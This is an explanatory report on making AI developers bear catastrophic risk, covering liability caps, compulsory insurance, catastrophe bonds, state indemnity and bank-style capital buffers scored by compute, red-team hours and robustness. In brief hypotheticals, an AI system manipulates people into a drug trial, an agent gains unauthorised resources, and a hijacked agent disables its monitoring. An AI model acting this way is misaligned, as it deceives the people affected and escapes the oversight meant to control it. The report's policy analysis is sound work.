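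A company's incentives look more hopeful when judged by its market value. Bankruptcy would wipe out its owners' shares, whose value includes expected future profits, so a company worth $700 billion on the stock market would take the precaution in the example even if it had only $50 billion in cash. The large technology companies are worth trillions. But much of a developer's value lies in its staff and reputation and could vanish in a catastrophe, so the prospect of losing that value may deter the owners even if none of it is left to compensate victims.

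Trout concluded that a shortage of assets is not the AI industry's main problem, and called this surprising. Trout's earlier work had treated it as the main one. Trout thinks the race for market share, the ease with which rivals copy safety research, and the overconfidence of young companies all matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is an appeal to intuition, but the worked example supports it, since both sums are far below $600 billion. The evidence that limited assets matter in other industries is firmer. Studies of environmental hazards that Trout cites, including one on oil and gas drilling, found that companies with less to lose take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

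### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the worked example, full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $10 billion a year, and $9.5 billion of that would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution, it can charge $5 billion instead of $10 billion to a developer that has, and the developer will spend $3 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums.

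Compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. Every developer then pays the same premium, so a fully insured company gains nothing from being careful. The utility company in Shavell's example might skip extra inspections or staff training that its insurer could not check, whereas without insurance it would at least have feared for its own money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats the point and also considers requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets, which is close to a bank's capital requirement. For AI, an insurer could fairly easily check that a developer had run a certain test, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff had taken a worrying result seriously.

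The larger difficulty is that nobody sells $1 trillion of cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses of every kind. If the developer in the example bought $20 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion, the precaution would cut its premium by $0.1 billion and save it $0.35 billion in total, but would cost $3 billion.

Trout therefore places more hope in insurers as inspectors. Trout would require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their own parent. A poorly designed law would require perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm and let insurers exclude the worst ones, and large companies would meet the requirement through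 captives. Few insurers would offer $2 billion of cover, and Trout hopes the shortage would push developers into forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because each member would pay for the others' disasters, the mutual would have a reason to inspect them all and fund safety research. If the developers refused to form one, the government could make the insurance industry set up a joint pool.

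The insurance shortage has already begun. Insurers have balked at covering OpenAI and Anthropic against multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

### The nuclear precedent

Much of this is modeled on nuclear power. American utilities largely refused to build reactors until they could get affordable insurance, which the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made available. The Act directed claims to a clearly identified party, capped liability, made insurance compulsory, and committed the government to covering losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect plants and charges more for riskier ones.

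The utilities also created their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs as a result.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, up to a cap set well above what they own. Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond a figure like $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but only make them do less. This is doubtful, because in the worked example a developer with $200 billion at stake would gain $1 billion from the precaution and still decline it.

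Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because a cap on liability makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes the incentive to prevent the most harmful ones. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators know what to require, which is not yet true of advanced AI. Nuclear power's safety record may therefore owe more to regulators than to insurers, and AI insurers would have no equivalent rules to build on.

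### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers who cannot carry a risk themselves sometimes sell it to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes doing this for AI with catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

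The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that for taking on such an uncertain risk. The yearly fee would then be 10 to 14% of the sum covered. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

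The money would at least be available when a catastrophe happened, whereas an overstretched insurer might be unable to pay. But $500 million would cover 0.05% of the harm in the worked example. The effect on safety would also be small. The proposal would charge lower fees to developers that an independent index rated as safer, but a company that pays $10 million a year cannot save more than that. If developers chose and paid the people who compiled the index, it could also suffer from the conflict of interest that undermined credit ratings before 2008.

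A catastrophe bond also needs a definition of the event that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to assign blame is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment but may miss the disaster that happens. Buyers of hurricane bonds like that hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably hit technology shares on the same day.

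The bonds could provide a public price for the risk. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought them at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. A lack of buyers might also mean only that investors did not know how to value the bonds.

### Making rivals pay

Other frontier developers have far more money than the bond market is likely to supply. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making them pay whatever the responsible company could not. Friedman took the idea from the guaranty funds of American states, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on a formula for its riskiness, much like the one the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, uses to charge banks based on their finances and risk.

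In the worked example, the responsible developer would pay $50 billion and its rivals $950 billion. The precaution would then save the rivals an average of $4.75 billion a year, so they would have good reason to insist on it, even if they had to pay the whole $3 billion themselves. Friedman expects developers to respond with shared safety tools, agreed standards and outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate.

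The obvious objection to making rivals pay is moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make them pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, so its owners would have just as much to lose as they do today. Friedman also considers letting rivals pay earlier if the company's collapse would interrupt valuable safety work, perhaps as a loan to the company. That exception would weaken the owners' incentive to avoid a catastrophe, and every developer would claim to qualify for it.

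Two other problems seem more serious. First, the rivals need to see the risks they would be covering, but developers guard their models and methods closely. The formula might not help much, because the inputs Friedman suggests, such as computing power, model size and revenue, measure a developer's size, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by becoming more careful. Second, the rivals might have to pay when they are least able to. After an AI catastrophe, customers and governments could turn against the whole industry, and the rivals would owe $950 billion just as their own value collapsed.

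### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to act before a catastrophe, while the developer can still pay. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The injured could sue for their harm. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, which could cause far more harm in another setting. Weil would let the court add punitive damages because the developer had created a risk of uninsurable catastrophe.

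This works only if near misses are common enough. Weil calculates that the damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. In the worked example, the harm is 20 times what the developer owns, so there must be at least 20 near misses per catastrophe. That means one near miss every five years, each costing the developer its entire $50 billion. If the precaution also halved the number of near misses, it would save the developer about $5 billion a year. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would save about $2.75 billion a year, and the developer would decline to take the precaution.

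Trout (2024) raises several objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Punitive damages on this scale would be new in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Harms that reliably signal a coming catastrophe may be hard to find. Judges and juries would have to estimate the risk case by case, and their estimates would vary so much that a developer might do better spending its money on lawyers. Weil accepts that courts would need much better methods for estimating such risks.

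The scheme also gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Similarly, lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Weil's proposal would therefore need to require incident reporting and protect whistleblowers.

### A state indemnity

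A government can promise to pay for losses that no insurer or group of rivals could cover, and can charge for the promise in advance. Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, and the fee rises with the estimated risk. In the worked example, a fair fee for covering the $950 billion that the developer could not pay would be $9.5 billion a year, in effect a tax equal to the externality. The precaution would halve the fee to $4.75 billion and save the owners another $0.25 billion directly, so the developer would gain $5 billion from taking it, the same as society. No other remedy discussed here makes the two gains equal without someone having to find $950 billion beforehand.

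The state already carries part of this risk without charging for it, because it would probably have to help the victims anyway. But Trout notes that even governments are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages) against a threat to human survival, for which no payment could make amends.

To set the fee, the government would survey independent experts and the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore its answers when calculating that developer's fee. Most of the revenue would go to safety research.

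American nuclear operators have also paid fees for a state indemnity, but the government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same defect, so the experts would need to assess each developer's precautions as well as the size of its models.

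### Can anyone price the risk?

All of these schemes except Friedman's require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied how insurers handled cyberattacks, argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that rewards safer companies. The technology changes quickly, and developers know far more about it than insurers do.

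Trout replies that experts can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout also argues that an insurer that cannot rank developers by safety can still discourage reckless expansion by charging more to those that operate on a larger scale, and can refuse to cover those that lack basic safeguards. Trout adds that cyber insurance has stayed profitable with fairly crude prices. But cyber insurers have managed this partly by excluding or limiting catastrophic losses, which are the ones that matter here.

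Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's 1975 estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate much more accurate. This shows that the market can estimate risk better than official experts when data are scarce, although insurers usually charge extra when they are unsure, so their high premiums may have reflected caution more than knowledge.

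Insurers have also missed risks entirely. Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew the cover or raised its price enormously. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price a rare danger reasonably well once they have thought of it, and recommends that they rehearse AI disaster scenarios.

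The fee for a state indemnity can be somewhat inaccurate and still lead the developer to take precautions. In the worked example, the developer would take the precaution even if the experts underestimated the risk by about 40%. If they underestimated it by a factor of 50, which was the gap between the government's and the insurers' nuclear estimates, the precaution would cut the fee by only about $0.1 billion and the developer would decline it.

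## Could AI developers be made to hold something like bank capital?

Bank capital rules tie the risks a bank may take to the money its owners have put in. A government could similarly require AI developers to keep money in reserve, but any reserve they could afford would be tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe. A newer proposal keeps the structure of a bank capital requirement but replaces the money with safety testing and limits on what a model may do.

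### How a capital requirement works

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight, which reflects how risky the asset is, and adds up the results. The invented bank below has assets of 100 and capital of 6. The weights are typical of the standard American rules in 2026.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
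|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank's capital ratio is 6 divided by 60, or 10%. If it sold its government bonds and lent the money to businesses, its total assets would still be 100, but its risk-weighted assets would rise to 80 and its ratio would fall to 7.5%. To get back to 10%, its owners would have to provide another 2 in capital.

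The weights are rough, and regulators can change them. In March 2026 American regulators proposed cutting the weight on business loans from 100% to 95% for all but the largest banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). That change would raise the invented bank's ratio to 10.3%, though its loans would be no less risky.

Some banks may use their own estimates of risk instead of the standard weights, if their supervisor agrees. They start from the expected loss on their loans:

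expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Suppose the bank's business borrowers each have a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank loses 45% of what a defaulter owes. If the bank's exposure to these borrowers is 40, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.45 × 40, or 0.36 a year. Exposure can also include credit that customers have arranged but not yet used, because firms in trouble tend to draw on it before they default.

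The bank treats the expected loss as a cost of doing business and charges enough interest to cover it. It holds capital for much worse years. As Nagaraj and Lee explain, the international formula bases the capital requirement on the gap between the average loss and a loss so large that the bank should exceed it in only one year in 1,000. That gap depends heavily on how often borrowers default together.

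### Why the requirement changes with the economy

Suppose 1.5 of the invented bank's business loans go bad and it recovers nothing. Its capital falls to 4.5, its risk-weighted assets fall to 58.5, and its ratio drops to 7.7%. It could return to 10% by raising 1.35 from shareholders, but investors rarely want to buy bank shares in a recession. It could instead sell 13.5 of its business loans, about a third of those it has left. If every bank does the same, the recession gets worse, as Crockett warned.

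The counter-cyclical buffer is meant to prevent this. Regulators raise the requirement during a lending boom, usually by no more than 2.5 percentage points, and lower it again in a downturn. If 2 points of the invented bank's 10% were a counter-cyclical buffer, removing it would cut the requirement to 8%, and the bank would need to sell only 2.25 of its loans instead of 13.5. Regulators judge whether a boom is under way partly by how far the ratio of credit to GDP has risen above its long-run trend, but the final decision is theirs.

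### Absorbing losses and risking the owners' money

Capital absorbs losses and gives owners a reason to refuse bad gambles. A rule can do one without the other. If taxpayers filled a bank's reserve fund, the fund would absorb losses but would not make the owners more careful. A fine for reckless lending would make them more careful but would not provide money to protect depositors when the loans went bad.

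A bank's capital protects the public by absorbing losses, which reach outsiders only when the capital runs out. An AI catastrophe would hurt outsiders immediately, however much capital the developer held, and that capital could only help compensate them afterwards.

### The rules in 2026

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and bank regulators, sets international standards that each country writes into its own law. The committee developed its current standard, Basel III, in response to the 2008 financial crisis and finished the last parts in 2017. The European Union began applying most of those parts in January 2025, and Britain has set January 2027 as its start date. The United States had not adopted them at the start of December 2026.

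The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) sets out the requirements for each large bank in America, which have up to three parts. Every bank needs at least 4.5% in the most reliable kind of capital, mainly shareholders' money and past profits. It also needs a buffer of at least 2.5%, based partly on its stress test results, and the biggest banks face a surcharge.

| Bank | Minimum | Stress buffer | Surcharge | Total |
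|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| U.S. Bancorp | 4.5% | 2.6% | none | 7.1% |
| DB USA (part of Deutsche Bank) | 4.5% | 11.5% | none | 16.0% |

These parts add up to the whole requirement because the American counter-cyclical buffer is currently zero. The Federal Reserve has frozen the stress buffers until 2027 while it revises its models, and in September it finalised changes to make the buffers less volatile. Most large banks have more capital than required. The 32 banks in the 2026 stress test had a combined capital ratio of 12.8% at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

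In 2023 American regulators tried to adopt the last parts of Basel III in a form that would have raised capital requirements significantly. They failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors opposed the plan (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). The regulators expect the March 2026 proposals to reduce the total capital in the banking system modestly but leave it well above its level before the 2008 crisis (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, who leads the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

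One of the proposals would tighten the rules by requiring banks with assets between $100 billion and $700 billion to count most unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. Silicon Valley Bank was in that range when it failed in 2023, and its capital ratio did not reflect large losses on its bonds. A capital ratio can therefore fail to show a serious weakness even in banking, where auditors check the accounts.

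### A reserve of money

Chatwell's proposal for AI comes from experience of bank trading desks. Traders profit from taking risks, so banks employ risk managers to restrain them, and after 2008 new laws gave those managers more power. Chatwell thinks AI labs resemble trading desks before those laws. Their alignment researchers, who try to make models act as their developers intend, have a role like risk managers, but they are paid partly in the lab's shares. A capital requirement would give the whole company a financial reason to take the researchers' work seriously.

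Chatwell would set the reserve as a percentage of a model's revenue. The rates are only illustrative.

| Type of model | Reserve as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Narrow model, with mathematical proof that most of its outputs stay within set limits | 1–3% |
| General frontier model that has passed standard evaluations and outside attempts to break it | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

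Requiring developers to set money aside is different from imposing a bank's capital requirement. A developer funded mostly by selling shares could easily pass a bank's capital test, even after spending the money on chips and training runs. Those could be worth little after a catastrophe, while a reserve in safe assets would keep its value. If the law reserved the money for victims, they would not have to share it with the developer's suppliers.

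Banks already face a similar capital requirement for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The March 2026 proposals would base that requirement on a bank's volume of business, with reductions for safer activities. This is a better precedent for Chatwell's reserve than the risk weights on loans, because it covers harm caused by a company's own conduct.

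However, the reserve would absorb very little of the loss from a catastrophe. The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion to lose and could cause a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion. If its yearly revenue were $20 billion, its reserve at the 35% rate would be $7 billion, or 0.7% of the harm.

The reserve would do slightly more to change the owners' incentives. If the $7 billion came out of the developer's existing $50 billion, the owners would have no more to lose than before. If they had to add new money, the $3 billion precaution would save them only another $35 million a year. They could benefit more if the precaution also lowered the developer's reserve rate. A cut from 35% to 10% would free $5 billion. Keeping money in safe assets might cost the owners 10% a year in lost returns, so freeing that amount would save them $0.5 billion a year. Together with the $0.25 billion benefit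 they already had, this is still far less than $3 billion. The lower rate would have to free $27.5 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, which is more than the developer's yearly revenue.

Chatwell's reserve can therefore give developers a limited incentive to reduce risk, mainly by acting like a tax on riskier models. It could also pay for cheaper precautions than the one in the example and compensate victims of smaller accidents. Chatwell prefers it to fines because companies would be unlikely to save for a fine they might never receive. Chatwell does not expect the reserve to stop the race between developers.

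Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A model that a company uses only for its own research earns nothing directly, so it would need no reserve, even if it were the company's most capable.

### Mehta's version without money

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts with the models that developers use internally. Developers often use their newest models this way before releasing them, and most current rules apply only on release. Mehta would require more safety work and tighter restrictions as the risk from such a model grows. Instead of money, the developer's "buffer" would consist of measures such as independent audits, isolation from networks and limits on how quickly it can give more people access.

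The proposal pairs the buffers with a reporting system, in which developers' staff, outside testers and government evaluators would send dangerous findings to a government office. The office would pass each finding to specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage, who would have agreed on a response beforehand. Mehta would begin with a voluntary trial, because the American agencies that might run the system have no power to demand such reports.

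Three scores determine the size of the buffer. The first, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used in training. A measures the model's autonomy, including its access to tools and ability to work on long tasks. R measures the model's reach, or how many users and other systems it can affect. Both A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. A model with no reach would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for very capable models, whose reach could grow quickly.

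Mehta illustrates the formula with Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside a large AI lab. It has write access to the system that tests and builds the lab's software, which gives it some influence over products outside the lab.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation (C) | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Disclosed by the lab |
| Autonomy (A) | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 |
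| Reach (R) | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 |

The best estimates give Model X a score of 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, so that a lab gains nothing by hiding information, and gets 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so only the higher score puts Model X in it.

Uncertainty about the agent's reach matters more to this result than the lab's incomplete disclosure of the agent's tools, which Mehta blames. If the lab proved that A was exactly 0.70, the cautious score would still be 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is in the strictest tier. If it instead proved that R was exactly 0.15, the score would fall to about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A lab would therefore need to know which other systems its agent can affect, which may be harder than listing the agent's tools.

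### Counting tests and measuring robustness

Mehta's second score, cumulative red-team hours (CRTH), measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each evaluator's hours (h) are multiplied by a weight for independence (ι) and another for access to the model (α), and the results are added up:

CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

An evaluator who can inspect the model's internal workings gets an access weight of 1, while one who can only send it ordinary requests gets 0.2. For Model X, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588:

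| Evaluator | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier in the example requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The safety institute could fill the gap with 1,030 more hours at its current level of access, or with 412 if the lab gave it full access, so the lab would have a reason to open its model to outsiders. But the lab's own team could also fill the gap with about 1,370 more hours, so a lab with enough staff could meet the requirement without any more independent testing.

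Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort. Ten experts who repeat the same attack learn less than ten who try different ones, so Mehta suggests discounting repeated work. A regulator would have to decide how to count testing by AI agents, which can try far more attacks in an hour than a person.

The third score, the alignment robustness score (ARS), measures from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to manipulate it and when it works on long or unfamiliar tasks. Mehta does not give an exact formula. Model X scores 0.62, below the 0.75 required in the example, because it reliably refuses dangerous requests in short tests but becomes less reliable on long tasks. An average like this could hide the failures that matter most. A model that behaves safely in 999 tasks out of 1,000 could score close to 1 even if it helped make a weapon in the remaining task.

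Since Model X is in the strictest tier and falls short on both testing and robustness, the lab must restrict its network access and stop it from writing to the software system until an independent audit is complete. The lab must also arrange more independent testing and may not give the model more users or tools in the meantime. Mehta chose the thresholds and access weights in this example to illustrate how the scores would work together. Nobody has tested whether 1,000 hours or a score of 0.75 marks a real difference in danger.

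### Larger labs and faster progress

Mehta would also classify some companies as systemically important AI institutions, a tier modelled on the surcharge for the largest banks. A lab would qualify based on its overall capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of other businesses that depend on it. It would then need larger buffers for all its models, while small developers and open-source projects would face few requirements.

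Buffers would tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly and relax when progress slowed, much like the counter-cyclical buffer in banking. The main indicator would be recent growth in the combined ECAR of the systemically important labs. Regulators would also watch results on standard tests of AI agents and whether models had crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They would have to respond publicly to these indicators but could use their own judgment. Mehta would measure growth over a few weeks to a few quarters, since AI changes much faster than bank lending. A single model that crossed a dangerous-capability threshold could face tighter controls immediately.

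However, the main indicator is flawed because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. If every lab advances at the same rate, these scores do not rise. Suppose a rival releases an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader, and the scale adjusts in proportion. Model X's autonomy score would halve, and its cautious ECAR would fall from 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It would leave the strictest tier although neither the model nor its uses had changed. Hacker and colleagues criticised the EU's AI Act for a similar flaw. Regulators could avoid this by comparing all models with a fixed starting year.

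The case for relaxing the buffers is also weaker for AI than for banking. A bank needs relief in a recession because losses have used up its capital and businesses still need loans. A slowdown in AI progress does not use up any safety measures, and the models already in service remain as dangerous as they were. Mehta argues for relaxing the buffers partly on the political grounds that rules which sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government.

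### What happens when companies measure their own risk

Banks that are allowed to estimate their own risk have often used that freedom to reduce the capital they need. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), using data on individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved to their own risk models in stages from 2007. Their estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than loans under the standard rules but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had told regulators.

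With an error of this size, the hypothetical bank might estimate a 2% chance of default when the true figure was 3%, and so understate its expected loss by a third.

Basel III introduced an output floor in response. A bank that uses its own models must report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the invented bank's models reduced its risk-weighted assets from 60 to 30, it would still have to report 43.5. With a 10% requirement, it would need capital of 4.35, compared with 3 under its own models and 6 under the standard rules. The American proposals of March 2026 would go further by stopping the largest banks from using their own models for the credit risk of loans. Banks could still use models for trading risk, with a standard method as a fallback.

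Mehta expects AI labs to manipulate their scores too, and suggests similar defences. Regulators would publish standard tables for autonomy and reach that any trained evaluator could apply. Labs would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the difference and penalise false reports. A lab could not avoid a large buffer by testing its model less, because fewer testing hours would increase the buffer.

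Standard tables would help, but they would be less reliable for AI than for banking, for two reasons. Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with actual loan defaults and show that the estimates were too low, but a lab that understates the chance of an AI catastrophe may never be found out unless one occurs. The standard risk weights for loans also rest on long records of losses, while the tables for AI would initially rest on expert opinion.

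Firms can also exploit standard categories. Before 2008, banks bought triple-A mortgage securities partly because regulators gave them low risk weights, even though some were much riskier than others. An AI lab could similarly give a model the most powerful tools that still counted as moderate autonomy. Copying the 72.5% floor would create another loophole. If the standard method gave Model X its cautious score of 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the lab's own estimate could go as low as 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below the strictest tier. In a system with fixed tiers, using the higher of the two scores would be safer.

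### Harms without a common unit

Nagaraj and Lee accept that some of the mathematics of bank risk applies to AI agents. They adapt the formula for expected loss into one for expected harm, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the number of people or systems it can affect. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of taking a harmful action at each step and takes 1,000 steps before anyone reviews its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5%. Severity depends on how likely people are to notice the harm in time and repair it.

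They also warn that multiplying average values can understate the risk if all the factors get worse together, and this warning applies to ECAR. Someone who takes over an agent may make harmful actions more likely, disable the monitoring and gain access to more systems at the same time. In their simulation, the true average harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. The numbers are illustrative, but the problem is general.

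Nagaraj and Lee nevertheless argue that capital has no counterpart for AI agents. One reason is that a bank measures its losses and its capital in money, while an agent can cause harms that have no common unit. In a single session it might expose a customer's records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. To combine these into one number, a regulator would have to decide how many dollars an exposed record is worth. Nagaraj and Lee think this would present a value judgment as a technical constant.

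This is a good argument for stating the judgment openly, but it does not rule out using a single number. Courts put a price on injuries, and governments do the same for lives when they decide whether a safer road is worth building. Bank risk weights also contain judgments, such as treating government bonds as risk-free. The objection is strongest for harms that have no accepted price, including most of the harm in a large AI catastrophe.

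The objection applies directly to Chatwell's reserve, because a reserve has to be a sum of money. Mehta avoids putting a price on harm, but ECAR still combines different dangers in one figure. Two models with the same computation, autonomy and reach get the same score, even if one could help someone create a pathogen and the other could not. Finding that difference would require separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

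### Safeguards that cannot replace one another

Nagaraj and Lee next object that the safeguards on an AI agent do not work like bank capital. A dollar of capital can absorb a dollar of loss from a mortgage, a business loan or a lawsuit. In the mathematics of risk, adding an amount m of capital reduces the further amount a bank needs by exactly m.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent that can edit patient records and send payments. Backups let the hospital restore records that the agent deletes, but they can't recover money it has sent abroad. A payment limit reduces how much money the hospital could lose but doesn't protect the records, so doubling the number of backups doesn't make up for a missing payment limit. The value of a safeguard also depends on circumstances, since a switch that shuts the agent down is useful only if someone notices the problem in time.

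Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. Regulators might let the hospital choose between a low payment limit with occasional human review and a higher limit with review of every payment, but require backups in both cases. They could also prohibit some substitutions entirely. Nagaraj and Lee raise a separate and more serious objection as well, that no reserve can compensate for irreversible harm.

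Mehta's proposal partly answers the objection about safeguards. Low scores for testing and robustness each increase the buffer separately, so a lab cannot make up for an unreliable model just by adding hours of testing. But a lab can still make trade-offs within each score. Ten hours of testing by its own team always count as much as three by a fully independent evaluator with the same access, so the lab can replace independent testing with enough of its own. In ECAR, a lab can offset greater autonomy by reducing reach. To prevent these trade-offs, a regulator could set a separate minimum for independent testing and a limit on autonomy.

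### Mehta's reply

Mehta acknowledges most of the differences between AI and banking. No accounting rule makes AI capability add up the way a balance sheet does, so auditors have less to check. Investors and trading partners do not constantly reassess a lab's risk as they do a bank's. AI can change within weeks, which leaves regulators little time to use their judgment. No central bank can rescue the system if the buffers fail. Mehta even says that ratios and tiers could make weak estimates look rigorous and give false assurance.

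Mehta argues that AI regulation should copy the function of bank capital rules, even if it cannot copy their form. This is persuasive for capital's influence on a company's decisions, but not for its ability to absorb losses. The buffers for Model X could not absorb a loss, because audits and network restrictions cannot pay victims or repair damage. But they could influence the lab's decisions before a loss occurs. A bank that falls below its buffers faces limits on the dividends and bonuses it can pay, and a lab that fell below its own would face limits on how it could use its model. To lift those limits, either company would have to reduce its risk or strengthen its buffers.

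Automatic restrictions would also address one of the failures before 2008, when regulators recorded problems but did not have to act on them. Under Mehta's system, a poor score would trigger specific restrictions, and a regulator would not have to decide each time whether the problem was serious enough to justify them.

The reply still depends on whether the scores measure danger. Mehta proposes testing the system with exercises that simulate events such as a theft from a lab or a sudden advance at several labs, and measuring how quickly people respond. These would show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a model with a worse score is more dangerous. A trial could examine that by recording incidents and near misses at many deployments and checking whether they were more frequent or more serious where the scores were worse. Even then, the results would mostly concern small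 failures, and regulators would have to assume that the same scores also help predict the risk of very large ones.

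## What can bank stress tests teach about testing AI models?

A bank's capital ratio describes its finances on a single date. A stress test estimates what that ratio would be after a severe but plausible shock, such as a deep recession, so that supervisors can act before the shock happens. Tests of AI models before release have a similar purpose, but they rarely estimate how much harm would follow if a model's safeguards failed. The developer also usually decides what a bad result means.

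### From a scenario to a capital requirement

Supervisors begin by writing a scenario. They might assume that over the next two years unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by 30%. They then use statistical models, fitted to records of past loans, to estimate each bank's losses and income in that scenario. The invented bank with 40 of mortgages, 40 of business loans and 20 of government bonds might have these results:

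| | Amount | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 6.0 | 10.0% |
| Losses on mortgages (3%) | −1.2 | |
| Losses on business loans (6%) | −2.4 | |
| Income before losses | +1.8 | |
| Capital left | 4.2 | 7.0% |

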